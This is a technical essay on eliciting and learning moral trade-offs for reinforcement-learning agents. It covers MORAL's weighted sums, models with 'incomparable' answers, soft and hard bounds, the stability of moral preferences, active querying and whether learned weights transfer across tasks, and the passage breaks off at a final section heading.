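Suppose the delivery robot can follow three policies. The first delivers ten packages per shift and helps nobody, the second delivers nothing and helps ten people, and the third delivers four packages and helps four people. Their returns are (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). None dominates another, so all three are on the Pareto front. With a weight of $w$ on packages and $1-w$ on people, they score $10w$, $10(1-w)$ and 4. One of the first two always scores at least 5, so the third policy is never optimal, whatever the value of $w$.

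A resident who cares about both packages and people, and wants neither neglected, could still prefer the compromise to both alternatives. If the resident says so in two comparison queries, the non-negative weights that best fit the answers under the Bradley-Terry model are both zero. Those weights would also describe a resident who cares about neither packages nor people.

Mixing policies removes the gap in the front. If the robot tosses a coin before each shift to choose between the first two policies, it averages (5, 5), which dominates (4, 4). Drago and colleagues note that weights can reach the whole front when the set of achievable returns is convex, as it is for randomised policies in finite environments. But in each shift, the robot still neglects either the packages or the people. No weights make the mixture the only optimal policy, either. At equal weights, it ties with the first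 two policies at 5 points, and at any other weights one of those two scores higher.

A non-linear utility can select the balanced policy directly. Nash welfare, for example, is the product of the totals, which is 16 for the balanced policy and 0 for the others. But this product is not a sum of rewards for single steps. The value of helping one more person depends on how many packages the robot has already delivered, so the robot has to keep track of its running totals, and standard training algorithms no longer apply directly. As with the Gini rule, the score also depends on whether the designers average before or after applying the utility. The coin toss scores 25 if they average before and 0 if they average after.

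### Why weights worked for MORAL's scripted respondents

Neither of MORAL's scripted respondents used a weighted sum. One ranked lives strictly before firefighting, and the other wanted fixed proportions of packages, people and tiles. Peschl and colleagues still found weights that led to roughly the desired behaviour, though for a different reason in each world.

In Emergency, the lower-ranked objective, task reward, is bounded, and the higher-ranked one, saving people, comes in whole units. The agent can earn at most 7.5 points of task reward by standing on the extinguisher cell for all 75 steps. If the norm reward gives one point per person saved, weights of 0.9 on the norm and 0.1 on the task make each rescue worth 0.9 and a full episode of firefighting worth 0.75. These weights reproduce every answer the respondent could give. A wide range of weights, including much lower ones on the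 norm, produces an agent that saves everyone first, because saving all six people takes only about 30 steps away from firefighting, or half a point of task reward per person.

This would not work for every strict priority. In an episode of 7,500 steps, one rescue would have to outweigh 750 points. If the first objective varied continuously, like the time an injured person spends waiting, no finite weight would make every tiny improvement outweigh a large gain in the second objective.

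In Delivery, a weighted sum can reproduce a fixed ratio between goals only if there are diminishing returns. Suppose a robot does the nearest jobs first, so that spending a share $t$ of its shift on packages lets it deliver $10\sqrt{t}$ packages and help $10\sqrt{1-t}$ people. Weights of 0.75 and 0.25 make it spend 90% of its time on packages. It then delivers about 9.5 packages and helps about 3.2 people, a ratio of exactly 3:1 before rounding. If each job took the same time however many the robot had done, the totals would be $10t$ and $10(1-t)$, and the same weights would make it deliver ten packages and help no one. Objects in Delivery are scattered at random, so diminishing returns are plausible. MORAL's success shows that weights could steer the agent to the right part of this particular front, but it doesn't show that they described what the respondent wanted.

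### Letting people answer "incomparable"

A respondent who compares the courier's shift with the helper's may think that neither is better but that they aren't equally good. Researchers usually make the respondent choose anyway or discard the pair, but Drago and colleagues treat this reaction as information. In their model, each of the four answers has a score that depends on $\boldsymbol\delta$, the list of differences between the two trajectories on $d$ objectives. Let $S$ be the sum of these differences and $D$ their spread, $D=\sqrt{\sum_i(\delta_i-S/d)^2}$.

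| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| The first is better | $S/2$ |
| The second is better | $-S/2$ |
| They are equal | $\alpha$ |
| They are incomparable | $\gamma D+\beta$ |

The probability of an answer is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of the exponentials of all four scores. The parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how readily the respondent answers "equal" or "incomparable", and $\gamma$ sets how sensitive they are to conflict. With one objective and only the first two answers, this is the Bradley-Terry model.

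In this example, the two objectives are packages delivered and people helped. The courier delivers six more packages than the helper and helps seven fewer people, so $\boldsymbol\delta=(6,-7)$, $S=-1$ and $D\approx9.19$. With $\alpha=1$, $\beta=0$ and $\gamma=0.5$, the scores are −0.5, 0.5, 1 and 4.6, so "incomparable" has a probability of 95%. The table also shows two other pairs and the result of forcing a choice.

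| Difference (packages, people) | First better | Second better | Equal | Incomparable | First better, if forced to choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (6, −7) | 0.6% | 1.6% | 2.6% | **95.2%** | 27% |
| (4, 4) | **93.6%** | 0.03% | 4.7% | 1.7% | 99.97% |
| (0, 0) | 17.5% | 17.5% | **47.5%** | 17.5% | 50% |

Forcing a choice hides the conflict. A difference of (7, −7) would also give 50%, so we cannot tell from forced answers whether two shifts are identical or each sacrifice something important. Forcing may also make answers less reliable. In a 2022 experiment by Costa-Gomes and colleagues, cited by Drago and colleagues, people who could defer a choice were more consistent than people who had to make one.

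However, people may answer "incomparable" for other reasons, such as a confusing video or a wish to finish quickly. Drago and colleagues recognise incomplete information as a separate cause but model only conflict between objectives. Their measure of conflict, $D$, is also imperfect because it reflects differences in size as well as in direction. If one shift is much better on people and equal on packages, it dominates the other, yet $D$ is large. With two or three objectives, a suitable $\gamma$ keeps "incomparable" less likely than the correct preference in such cases. With four or more, no value of $\gamma$ can both do this and make "incomparable" the most likely answer to every strong conflict.

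### Why the fitting problem cannot be convex

Learning the rewards means finding values that make the recorded answers as probable as possible, or equivalently minimise the sum of the answers' negative log-probabilities. The search is much easier when each negative log-probability is a convex function of the differences, as under the Bradley-Terry model. Drago and colleagues prove that no model with the four answers can have this convexity if it behaves sensibly for large conflicts and for identical trajectories.

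In some pairs, the first shift delivers $x$ more packages and helps $x$ fewer people. When $x$ is very large, whether positive or negative, "incomparable" should be the most likely of the four answers, so its probability stays above a quarter and its negative logarithm stays below $\log 4$. A convex function that isn't constant rises without limit in at least one direction. So if the negative logarithm is convex, the probability of "incomparable" must be the same for every $x$.

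At $x=0$ the shifts are identical, so "equal" should be more likely than "incomparable". At the ends it should be less likely, which convexity allows only if the probability of "equal" falls to zero there. The two preferences share the remaining probability at the ends, and neither can account for all of it because each must be less likely than "incomparable". Both therefore level off above zero, so by the same argument both are constant. But the four probabilities add up to one, so "equal" must be constant too, which contradicts its fall to zero.

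In practice, an ordinary optimiser can get stuck on rewards that are only locally the best fit. Drago and colleagues bound the error of such a solution, but part of the bound grows with the share of "incomparable" answers and does not shrink with more data. For two objectives, they describe how to find the best overall fit by solving many convex problems. They leave an efficient method for three objectives as an open question.

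### What the answers reveal about the Pareto front

Even when a weighted sum fits the answers perfectly, they may not identify the separate objectives. They always determine the sum of the objectives, though, so we can recover the policy that is best under equal weights for any number of objectives.

With two objectives, every policy that is optimal for some weights on the learned rewards is also optimal for some weights on the true ones. The reverse holds only if the designers know the respondent's sensitivity to conflict, $\gamma$. If they assume twice its true value, the learned objectives lie too close to their average. Weights from 0 to 1 on the learned rewards then correspond to weights from 0.25 to 0.75 on the true ones, so the search can miss the policies at either end of the front.

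With three objectives, the guarantee of Pareto optimality covers only weights close to equal, which make up about 60% of all weights. Policies for the other weights may be worse than some alternative on all three objectives, by up to a quarter of the largest range of any objective. Drago and colleagues say the guarantees become vacuous with more than three objectives.

They illustrated the ambiguity on a 5-by-5 grid, using 5,000 answers per run from a program that followed their model exactly. With two objectives, reaching a target cell and reaching the top row, the learned rewards closely matched the true ones except for added constants. When they added a third objective, avoiding obstacles, part of its penalty appeared in the learned rewards for the other two.

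This approach could replace the demonstrations in MORAL, but not the queries that set the weights. An "incomparable" answer shows that two objectives conflict, but not which should take priority.

### Asking for limits instead of weights

People can also express a trade-off by setting targets they would like to reach and limits they would refuse to cross. Chen, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds*, call an objective's target its soft bound and its limit its hard bound. Their main example is brachytherapy, a treatment that places a radiation source inside the body close to a tumour. A clinician might aim to cover more than 95% of the tumour and refuse any plan that covers less than 90%. For the bladder, the clinician might prefer a dose below 513 centigrays and rule out anything above 601.

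Bounds can select a policy that no weighted sum would select. If residents set a hard lower bound of three and a soft lower bound of five on both packages and people, the robot's policies with returns (10, 0) and (0, 10) each break a hard bound, so only the policy with returns (4, 4) remains.

In Chen and colleagues' method, the clinician states initial bounds and sees a small set of Pareto-optimal plans. The clinician then changes one bound, for example lowering the target for tumour coverage because every plan that meets it gives the bladder too much radiation. The algorithm treats the stated bounds as noisy estimates of the ones the clinician wants. It also treats the change as a ranking of the displayed plans by how close they are to the new bound, and updates a probability distribution over the weights. It then chooses new plans that should suit most of the bounds and weights that are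 still plausible. A separate component searches for good plans just outside the stated bounds, so that the clinician can check whether the bounds have excluded something better.

The ranking step is the most questionable part, because someone who raises a minimum may only want to rule out the plans below it, and their favorite plan may be far above it.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on synthetic problems, on treatment planning for three real cervical cancer cases, and in a user study in which people chose AI-generated images for the covers of educational magazines. They report that it improved efficiency and people's confidence in their decisions. However, the study included only three real medical cases, people can be confident in a poor choice, and choosing a magazine cover is very different from making a moral decision.

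Bounds on norms are most useful for things that designers can count, because a learned reward has no natural threshold. If the robot can detect breakages, a limit on broken vases per shift would let residents control the number directly, which they can't do with MORAL's weights.

### How steady people's moral choices are

All these methods assume that a respondent has a settled preference to learn. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested this by asking people the same moral questions repeatedly. Participants saw two fictional patients and chose which should receive the only available kidney. They answered 60 such questions per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the questions recurred in every session, with the order of the patients and their features shuffled to make the repeats harder to recognise.

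In the first study, the patients differed in the years of life they would gain, their number of children, their past drinking and their criminal record. In the second, they differed in years of life gained, elderly dependants, time on the waiting list, expected working hours and obesity. The researchers recruited participants online and analysed only those who had answered at least half of the questions, which left 19 of 30 in the first study and 52 of 82 in the second. The people who dropped out may have been less careful, so the results could understate how often people change their minds.

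When almost everyone agreed about a pair of patients, participants departed from their own usual choice at most 1% of the time. They did so more often when opinion was divided. In one pair, the first patient would gain 10 years of life, had an elderly dependant and had waited five years. The second would gain 20 years and work longer hours, but had no dependants, had waited three years and was obese. Participants chose the first patient 53% of the time and departed from their own usual choice 13.6% of the time. Across the four pairs that divided opinion most, the rate was between 10% and 14%, although the paper's abstract gives 10–18%. Only 5 of the 52 participants in the second study were consistent on every repeated question.

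These rates understate how often two answers conflict, because they compare each answer with the person's most common one. Someone who departs from their usual choice 14% of the time gives different answers on two separate occasions about 24% of the time.

Haste doesn't seem to explain the changes. In the second study, the unusual answers to the divisive questions took longer on average than the usual ones, for example 13.7 seconds compared with 9.1 for the pair described above. People also changed their answers more often when a weighted sum fitted to their own choices gave the two patients similar scores. The Bradley-Terry model predicts this for near ties, but the evidence is partly circular because the repeated questions were among those used to fit the weights, and inconsistent answers to a question pull the two patients' fitted scores closer together.

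To see whether people's general approach also changed, Boerstler and colleagues trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. They did the same with simulated answers from a fixed rule that used the features in strict order of priority. The table gives the average agreement between linear models.

| Models compared | First study | Second study |
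|---|---|---|
| Same person, different sessions | 84.8% | 82.7% |
| Fixed rule, different sessions | 90.3% | 89.3% |
| Different people, all sessions | 79.9% | 77.7% |

The simulated rule never changes, so its models disagree only because each is fitted to a limited number of answers. In the second study, this limit accounts for about 11 of the 17 percentage points of disagreement between models of the same person. The remaining six or seven points probably reflect real changes in people's judgments between sessions, which are smaller than a simple comparison of their fitted weights would suggest.

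### Why an early change of mind does the most damage

An active learner uses each answer both to update the weights and to choose the next question. Suppose the task weight lies between 0 and 1, the resident's true weight is 0.3, and the algorithm always asks about the middle of its current probability distribution. It first asks whether the weight is above or below 0.5, and the resident wrongly answers "above". If the algorithm assumes every answer is correct, it permanently rules out values below 0.5. It then asks about 0.75 and 0.625, and eventually settles just above 0.5.

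An algorithm that allows for a 5% error rate does better. After the wrong answer, it assigns the true half of the range a probability of 0.05. Each correct answer multiplies this by 1.9, so it takes four more correct answers to get back above 0.5, which is a large part of a budget of 25 queries. The same mistake would hardly matter near the end, when the range has narrowed to between 0.28 and 0.32. Random queries keep covering the whole range, so later answers are more likely to expose an early error.

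Early answers are also likely to be the least settled. In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) cite psychological research showing that people in unfamiliar situations form their preferences while making their first few choices. They simulated respondents who changed their weights once, after 10, 20 or 30 comparisons, and compared random queries with two active methods over at most 50 comparisons. One active method chose the pair closest to its current decision boundary, and the other chose pairs by information gain. The researchers measured how many of 1,000 new choices the learned weights predicted, and averaged the results over 50 simulated respondents for each setting.

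Before the change, both active methods predicted better than random queries. With five features, selection by information gain usually overtook random queries again within 10 to 20 further comparisons. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 comparisons, in many of the tests neither active method regained its advantage, and sometimes both did worse than random queries until the end.

The benefit of active selection also depends on how respondents are inconsistent. When simulated respondents made errors mainly on close calls, choosing queries by information gain still beat choosing them at random, even with a lot of noise. When respondents' weights varied slightly from question to question, active selection had almost no advantage. The kidney studies contain signs of both patterns. The link between changed answers and close calls favours active selection, but the differences between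 sessions count against it.

The designers of a system like MORAL could reduce the risk with little extra effort. They could start with practice queries, discard the answers, and then repeat a few of the early real queries later. If the answers to the repeated queries have changed, the algorithm can give less weight to the old ones or start again. MORAL treats every answer as equally current, which is hard to justify for moral questions.

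### When a weighted sum is good enough

The philosopher Shelly Kagan argued in 1988 that the moral importance of one factor can depend on the others, so fixed weights can't describe it. Keswani and colleagues give the example of someone who cares more about a patient's dependants if the patient is young. They tested how much this matters by fitting linear models to respondents whose judgments weren't linear. When there were few interactions between features relative to the number of features, active queries still gave better predictions than random ones after 30 comparisons. Predictions got worse as the interactions increased. For respondents who followed if-then rules, active selection helped slightly when there were many features and not at all when there were few.

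A linear model can include an interaction if the designers add it as another component, such as the number of dependants multiplied by an indicator for young patients. This keeps the weights simple to calculate but requires more answers. Three features have three possible pairwise interactions, while ten have 45, so the designers need some idea of which ones people use.

The best practical argument for the weighted sum is that it needs few answers and people can inspect it. Inconsistent answers also distort more flexible models more easily. In the second kidney study, random forests, which can represent if-then rules, agreed across one person's sessions 79.6% of the time, compared with 82.7% for linear models. If people depart from their own usual choice 14% of the time, a slightly wrong formula may add little to the error on any single question.

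Inconsistencies in people's answers tend to average out over many answers, but a wrong formula keeps producing the same mistake. The weighted sum is most reliable for modest trade-offs between acceptable options, such as one more package against one more clean tile. It is least reliable when people insist on a minimum or a balance, because a trajectory can then earn a high total despite the shortfall or imbalance they object to. Designers can check for this by fitting the weights without some of the answers, especially those about balanced and extreme trajectories, and testing whether the weights predict them.

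## Whether the chosen trade-off survives a change of task

Answering queries takes people's time, so the delivery robot's designers would like to keep the weights when it moves to another district or gets another job. Such a move can change the policies available to the robot, the accuracy of the learned norm rewards, and the respondent's priorities. Any one of these changes can make the trade-off unsuitable, and each needs a different remedy.

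### A rate of exchange or a level

Suppose only packages and people matter, and the respondent's answers have led to weights of 0.5 each. The robot then moves to a route with many more packages but about the same number of people who need help.

| Policy | Packages and people, old route | Score | Packages and people, new route | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly deliveries | (10, 2) | 6 | (30, 2) | **16** |
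| Mixed | (8, 6) | **7** | (20, 6) | 13 |
| Mostly helping | (3, 8) | 5.5 | (8, 8) | 8 |

On the new route, the robot drops the mixed policy and helps two people per shift instead of six. This is the correct result for equal weights, which make helping one person worth one package. Helping four fewer people would have gained the robot only two packages on the old route, but it gains ten on the new one. Because the weights fix only the rate of exchange between the norm and the task, how often the robot follows the norm can change with the route.

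A respondent who really values helping one person as much as delivering one package should welcome the change. Another respondent may want the robot to help at least six people per shift and then deliver as many packages as it can. On the old route, he ranks the mixed policy first and "mostly deliveries" last. Any task weight between about 0.29 and 0.46 reproduces all his answers, so testing the weights on held-out answers would not reveal the problem. But on the new route, every weight in that range selects the policy that helps two people, so the designers have to ask him again.

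Estimating his weights more precisely would not help. The mixed policy is optimal for task weights from 0.286 to 0.667 on the old route and from 0.143 to 0.286 on the new one. The two ranges meet only at 2/7 (about 0.286), where the mixed policy ties with another policy on each route.

Respondents who want fixed proportions, like the scripted one in MORAL's Delivery world, have the same problem. In the earlier example with diminishing returns, weights of 0.75 and 0.25 gave three packages for every person helped. If the robot could deliver three times as many packages for the same amount of work, the same weights would give 27 packages per person. A minimum like those Chen and colleagues let clinicians set would carry over better, because requiring the robot to help at least six people selects the mixed policy on both routes. But the robot could not meet that minimum in a district where only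 four people need help.

A new job raises a further problem because it replaces the task reward. If the robot starts watering street trees at one point per tree, its old weight on packages doesn't show what a tree is worth. The ratio between helping and cleaning can still carry over, but the respondent has to answer at least a few queries that compare watering trees with helping people or cleaning tiles.

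### Learned rewards in a new environment

The argument so far assumes that the norm rewards still measure the right things after the move. Fu and colleagues designed AIRL's split network with this in mind. Suppose the robot has learned that turning left at a corner is good because people often need help on the bench there. If the reward is attached to the action, the robot keeps turning left after the city moves the bench, whereas a reward attached to the state of being beside someone who needs help still applies wherever those people are. Fu and colleagues' proof therefore covers only $g(s)$, the state-only part of the network, and only true rewards that also depend on state alone. It also assumes predictable outcomes, and outcomes on a crowded pavement aren't predictable.

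Peschl and colleagues split MORAL's network only to match the original implementation. They use its full output $f$, which includes the added terms $\gamma h(s')-h(s)$, rather than $g$ alone, so the proof does not cover their norm rewards. This does limited harm because $f$ depends on the state the robot actually reaches, not on the action that used to lead there. With $\gamma=1$, the added terms sum over a trajectory to $h$ at the last state minus $h$ at the first. This difference can matter because shifts end. Suppose $h$ is 3 beside a person and 0 at the depot. Ending a shift beside someone then earns three points more than ending it at the depot, even if the robot helps nobody. The designers might not notice this until the robot gets a job that requires it to return to the depot.

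Switching to $g$ would not be a simple fix either, because discarding $h$ could discard the norm. The demonstrators in Delivery earned a point when they helped someone, so their reward depended on an action. The added terms can represent this reward exactly. If $h$ is the number of people helped so far, $h(s')-h(s)$ is 1 when the robot helps someone and 0 otherwise.

The constant that AIRL leaves undetermined also causes trouble unless shifts have a fixed length. If the new job ends as soon as the robot finishes, an extra 0.1 per step makes a 50-step shift worth two points more than a 30-step shift with the same results, which gives the robot a reason to work slowly.

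The available evidence suggests that the learned rewards are fragile even without a change of task. Peschl and colleagues attribute the drop they saw when training a new agent on an AIRL reward to entanglement between the reward and the states that AIRL's own policy visited. They note that Gleave and Habryka reported a similar result in 2018. One possible cause is that the discriminator is trained mostly on competent behaviour towards the end of training, when it no longer needs to penalise beginners' mistakes. A new agent still makes those mistakes and needs the penalties to learn. A new district can cause a similar problem by taking even a skilled agent to states that AIRL never covered. MORAL's declining returns on MO-Hopper in *LEMUR* may be another sign of this fragility.

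Demonstrations from several environments might help. Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis proposed in 2024 to choose the environments where experts' demonstrations would reveal the most about their rewards. For the robot, this could mean recording the helpers on streets where the people who need help are in different places, so that "turn left" and "go to the person" no longer coincide.

### The normalising constant can change the weights

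MORAL divides each learned reward by the total that the imitation policy collects, and that total depends on the environment. Suppose the helping reward gives one point per person and the helpers' imitation policy helps eight people per shift. With weights of 0.1 on packages and 0.8 on helping, each person helped adds $0.8/8=0.1$ to the score, as much as one package.

In a busier district, the same imitation policy helps 16 people. If the designers recalculate the constant there and keep the weights, each person helped adds only 0.05, half as much as before, even though the respondent's preferences haven't changed. Suppose the robot can now either deliver 20 packages and help 10 people, or deliver 14 packages and help 18 people. With the old constant, the second option wins by 3.2 to 3.0. With the new one, the first wins by 2.5 to 2.3. Doubling the helping weight to 1.6 would restore the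 original trade-off, but MORAL's prior doesn't allow weights above 1, so the designers would have to halve the task weight instead.

Keeping the old constant preserves the rate of exchange, so the designers should store the constants with the weights and move them together. If they run AIRL again in the new district, the old constants will not be enough, because the new network will have its own scale. They could score the same set of recorded shifts with both networks and rescale the new network's scores until the differences between shifts match. This works only if both networks rank the shifts in roughly the same order.

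### When the person's priorities change

A respondent may also want a different trade-off because the task is different. Someone who wants the robot to stop for everyone while it delivers shoes may want fewer stops while it delivers insulin. This change does not depend on the available policies or the learned rewards. Unlike the inconsistency in people's moral answers, it would persist however carefully they answered.

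Methods that carry weights between tasks usually assume that the right trade-off stays the same. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (Tung, Hayes and Roncone, 2025) notes that preferences can vary with context, but its method assumes that one true reward holds in every environment. This is plausible for a dislike of rough ground, but less so for a moral judgement that depends on how urgent the job is. Urgency could be added as an extra component, which would require more queries. But the designers would have to think of it first, because answers about shoes will not reveal that urgency matters.

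### Corrections across a series of tasks

If the person's priorities stay the same, a series of different tasks can be an advantage. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) studies an agent that works for one person on many tasks. The person's reward in each task is $\theta_\star+R$, where $R$ is the task's known reward and $\theta_\star$ is an unknown reward that stays the same across tasks. For example, $R$ might reward a car for parking parallel to the kerb, while $\theta_\star$ covers courtesy, such as not boxing in neighbouring cars. The agent proposes a policy for each task. If the policy falls short of the best one by more than $\epsilon$, this counts as a mistake, and the person demonstrates the right behaviour.

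Like MORAL, this setup separates the task reward from the norms, but it needs no separate weights because the size of $\theta_\star$ already expresses how much the norms matter compared with the task. As in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, a single task can't determine $\theta_\star$, but the agent only needs an estimate accurate enough to avoid mistakes.

The algorithm keeps an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, that contains every $\theta$ still possible, and acts as if its centre $c$ were correct. Let $\mathbf{x}$ measure how much of each kind of behaviour the agent's policy produces, and $\mathbf{x}^\star$ the same for the person's policy. A correction means that the person's policy is better by more than $\epsilon$ under the true reward, although the agent's policy looked at least as good under $c$:

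$$(\theta_\star+R)\cdot(\mathbf{x}^\star-\mathbf{x})>\epsilon,\qquad (c+R)\cdot(\mathbf{x}^\star-\mathbf{x})\le 0$$

Subtracting the second inequality from the first gives

$$(\theta_\star-c)\cdot(\mathbf{x}^\star-\mathbf{x})>\epsilon$$

The task reward has cancelled out, so the robot learns something from a correction during deliveries that it can also use when watering trees. The inequality rules out half of the ellipsoid. The algorithm then encloses the remaining half in a smaller ellipsoid and continues from its centre.

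With $d$ unknown numbers in $\theta_\star$, the agent makes at most

$$2d(d+1)\ln\frac{4\sqrt d}{\epsilon}$$

mistakes, however many tasks it faces and whoever chooses them. For two norms and $\epsilon=0.1$, on a scale where the norms' total value lies between −1 and 1, the limit is 48. Amin and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, any algorithm makes a number of mistakes of at least the order of $d\log(1/\epsilon)$.

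The limit is useful only if $d$ is small. In their basic version, $\theta_\star$ has a separate value for every state. Even if a state were just the robot's position on a 16-by-16 grid, the limit would be about 840,000. It is much lower when the reward is a weighted sum of known features. MORAL's learned norm rewards could serve as these features, and each correction would adjust the value of helping or cleaning. But the guarantee would depend on those rewards meaning the same thing in every task, which AIRL doesn't ensure.

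The person can provide much more information if the agent chooses the tasks. Suppose that in every state the person can either stay or move to a reference state worth zero, and the agent adds a known task reward for staying. If the person stays, the norm reward of that state plus the task reward is at least zero. The agent can then raise or lower the task reward to halve the remaining range of norm rewards with each demonstration. Five demonstrations narrow a value between −1 and 1 to within about 0.03 for all states at once, because each demonstration shows what the person would do in every state. The demonstrations therefore show how much task reward the person would give up for the norm.

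In practice, people demonstrate single trajectories rather than complete policies. In the version for trajectories, the person takes over from the state in which the agent made its mistake, because a fresh start might never reach that state. The algorithm also has to average several corrections before it can safely rule anything out. The limit then grows to order $d^2/\epsilon^2$, ignoring logarithmic factors. These results are all theoretical and assume that the person notices every serious mistake and demonstrates the best behaviour.

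They also assume that the person has a fixed rate of exchange. The respondent who wants six people helped chooses the mixed policy on both routes. His choice implies that helping a person is worth between 0.5 and 2.5 packages on the old route, and between 2.5 and 6 on the new one. Only a value of exactly 2.5 fits both, and a third route could easily leave no value that fits. The limit on mistakes would then no longer apply, but the designers would learn from the contradiction that he wants a set number of people helped.

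### Combining rewards from different sources

The designers may also end up with several norm rewards that were meant to be the same, for example because they ran AIRL separately on the helpers' recordings from two districts. Suppose the first network gives −2 for crossing a lawn and the second gives +1. Averaging them gives −0.5, a mild penalty that matches neither network.

MORAL would treat the two networks as separate components and let the respondent weight them. This makes sense if people in the two districts disagree about lawns, but not if one network is wrong. In that case, the respondent's choice also changes the weight on everything else the faulty network rewards. Peschl and colleagues point to a more formal approach by Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, who in 2021 studied criteria for combining reward functions from several sources. One criterion is that the combined reward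 should remain informative about desirable behaviour. MORAL drops the formal assumptions behind that work so that its method works with neural networks.

A cautious robot could rely on the two networks wherever they agree. Where they disagree, as on lawns, it would avoid the lawn if a detour is easy and ask the respondent if it isn't. But if the networks disagree about nearly everything, this policy gives the robot almost no guidance, and collecting new demonstrations would be a better use of people's time.

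### Asking about environments the robot has not seen

Queries can also cover several environments from the start, as in CRED, a method from Tung and colleagues. CRED assumes known features, such as the distance a robot travels over grass or gravel, and learns a person's weights on them from comparison queries. Like MORAL, it keeps a probability distribution over the weights, but it creates its queries differently.

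CRED first draws a varied set of plausible weights and trains a policy for each. It then simulates a trajectory from every policy and picks the pair with the highest information gain. The two trajectories show what the robot would do under different weights, whereas both of MORAL's come from the same policy. An outer search repeats these steps in altered environments, for instance with grass turned into gravel, to find the one that gives the most informative pair. The person then compares that pair, so the environment they are shown may not exist.

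The 2025 tests come close to directly testing whether weights learned in one environment still work in another. In the first, ten simulated users with different weights answered queries based on one 15-by-15 grid with four kinds of ground, and a robot then used the learned weights on three other grids. In the second, training used an artificial network of nine junctions, and the test used real street maps. The table shows the average loss of reward in the test environments, compared with a policy trained on the true weights.

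| Source of the queries | Loss on new grids | Loss on street maps |
|---|---|---|
| CRED | 0.70% | 0.01% |
| Random trajectories | 4.43% | 0.33% |
| One policy for the average weights, with random actions | 6.32% | 0.62% |
| The same policy, in designed environments | 4.77% | 3.49% |
| Policies for different weights, in one environment | 4.54% | 1.72% |

CRED did best in both tests, although its advantage was statistically significant only on the grids. Neither of its two components was enough alone. With the simpler methods, users who answered queries in only one environment still ended up with weights that lost little reward elsewhere. Weights seem to transfer well when the features are known and the user's true weights never change. The experiment guaranteed both conditions, so it doesn't show that weights on learned norms would transfer equally well.

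*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to landing a spacecraft, moving a cup across a cluttered table and navigating streets. The correlation between the learned and true rewards, measured over a wide range of feature values, reached 0.998 for landing, 0.979 for moving the cup and 0.906 for navigation. Choosing environments deliberately generally worked better than choosing them at random, except in navigation, where random trajectories in random environments were competitive. These trajectories did not have to reach the goal, which made them more varied but harder for people to interpret.

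In a study with 25 people, each participant answered six queries per task and method. The table gives the median correlations.

| Task | CRED | Random trajectories in random environments | One policy for the average weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a cup | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Navigation | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.38 |

Participants also found CRED's comparisons easier and less mentally demanding. However, Tung and colleagues told them what to prefer, such as keeping the cup away from electronics, so that there was a correct answer to measure against. The study therefore shows that six well-chosen queries can recover an assigned preference fairly accurately, but not whether people's own priorities stay the same from one environment to another.

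Varying the environment would also help to distinguish respondents who want a fixed level of something from those who would trade one goal for another at a steady rate. Hardly any single set of weights can explain the answers that the respondent who wants six people helped gives on the two routes, and the designers could take the poor fit as a warning. CRED itself would only look for the weights that best fit all the answers, because it assumes a weighted sum.

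Using CRED with MORAL's learned rewards would be riskier, because the environments that reveal most about the weights may be those where the norm rewards are least reliable. Suppose an imagined street has people sitting on benches, and the helping network treats them as people who have fallen. The respondent prefers the shift in which the robot drives past them. The algorithm can fit this preference only by lowering the weight on helping, so the robot also stops less often for people who really have fallen. Before using an imagined environment, the designers would need to check that the norm rewards still rank a few obvious cases correctly.

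### Whether the trained policy generalises

Even with correct rewards and weights, a policy may not work in an environment it wasn't trained for. The designers can retrain it for each new environment, but for MORAL this takes millions of steps. The alternative is to train one agent for many environments and many weights. Teoh, Varakantham and Vamplew (2025), in *On Generalization Across Environments In Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, tested how well current algorithms do this when the true rewards are known.

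They trained eight multi-objective algorithms in six kinds of environment, changing details such as gravity, friction or the layout after every episode. In each test environment, they compared the agent's set of policies with the best set they had, which usually came from specialist agents trained only in that environment. The score is the hypervolume of the agent's policies divided by that of the reference set, after rescaling each objective to the same range. A score of 1 means the agent covers the trade-offs as well as the reference set does. The table gives the average of the middle half of the results for the best algorithm.

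| Environment | Best score |
|---|---|
| Lunar lander | 0.66 |
| One-legged robot (hopper) | 0.56 |
| Humanoid robot | 0.41 |
| Grid with lava | 0.37 |
| Two-legged robot (cheetah) | 0.28 |
| Super Mario Bros. | 0.07 |

The best algorithm for the hopper and the cheetah was a version of the one that *LEMUR* uses to train its policies. A good set of policies in one environment therefore doesn't guarantee a good set in others. In a separate test, Teoh and colleagues left one Super Mario stage out of training, although it looked similar to three of the others. The agents scored close to zero on this stage, which the researchers take as a sign that the agents had memorised stages instead of learning general skills. That may be right, but the agents scored so low in the main Super Mario test that they had little skill to transfer.

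One cause they describe is that many multi-objective algorithms keep an archive of policies and discard any that another policy dominates. In the robot example, a mixed policy that returns (20, 6) on the new route appears to dominate one that returns (8, 6) on the old route, so the algorithm discards the second, even if it is the best mixed policy for the old route. The archive therefore fills up with policies that suit easy or rewarding environments, and the agent does badly in the others.

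The hopper tests also suggest that the best weights can depend on the environment even when the goal doesn't. Teoh and colleagues scored every policy by one fixed goal, which mainly rewarded moving forward without falling. Under normal conditions, the best-scoring policy had a high weight on speed. On a slippery floor, the best one balanced speed with keeping the body high. In the hardest environment, which combined a slippery floor with an unbalanced body and weak joint damping, the best one emphasised height and low effort. Several multi-objective agents also scored much higher than an agent trained directly on the fixed goal.

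Teoh and colleagues conclude that there may be no single weighting that works best everywhere. But the fixed goal is itself a weighted sum, so its own weights would always be best if the agent behaved optimally for any weights in any environment. Other weights gave better results because the agent's training was imperfect. For example, a high weight on body height may keep the robot from falling in a situation it never fully learned to handle.

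This matters for MORAL because its respondent also judges what an imperfectly trained agent does. The answers may lead to weights that compensate for the agent's weaknesses in one district, and those weaknesses may be different in another. The respondent might then have to answer the queries again, even if their priorities really are a weighted sum and never change.

### An experiment that would settle the question

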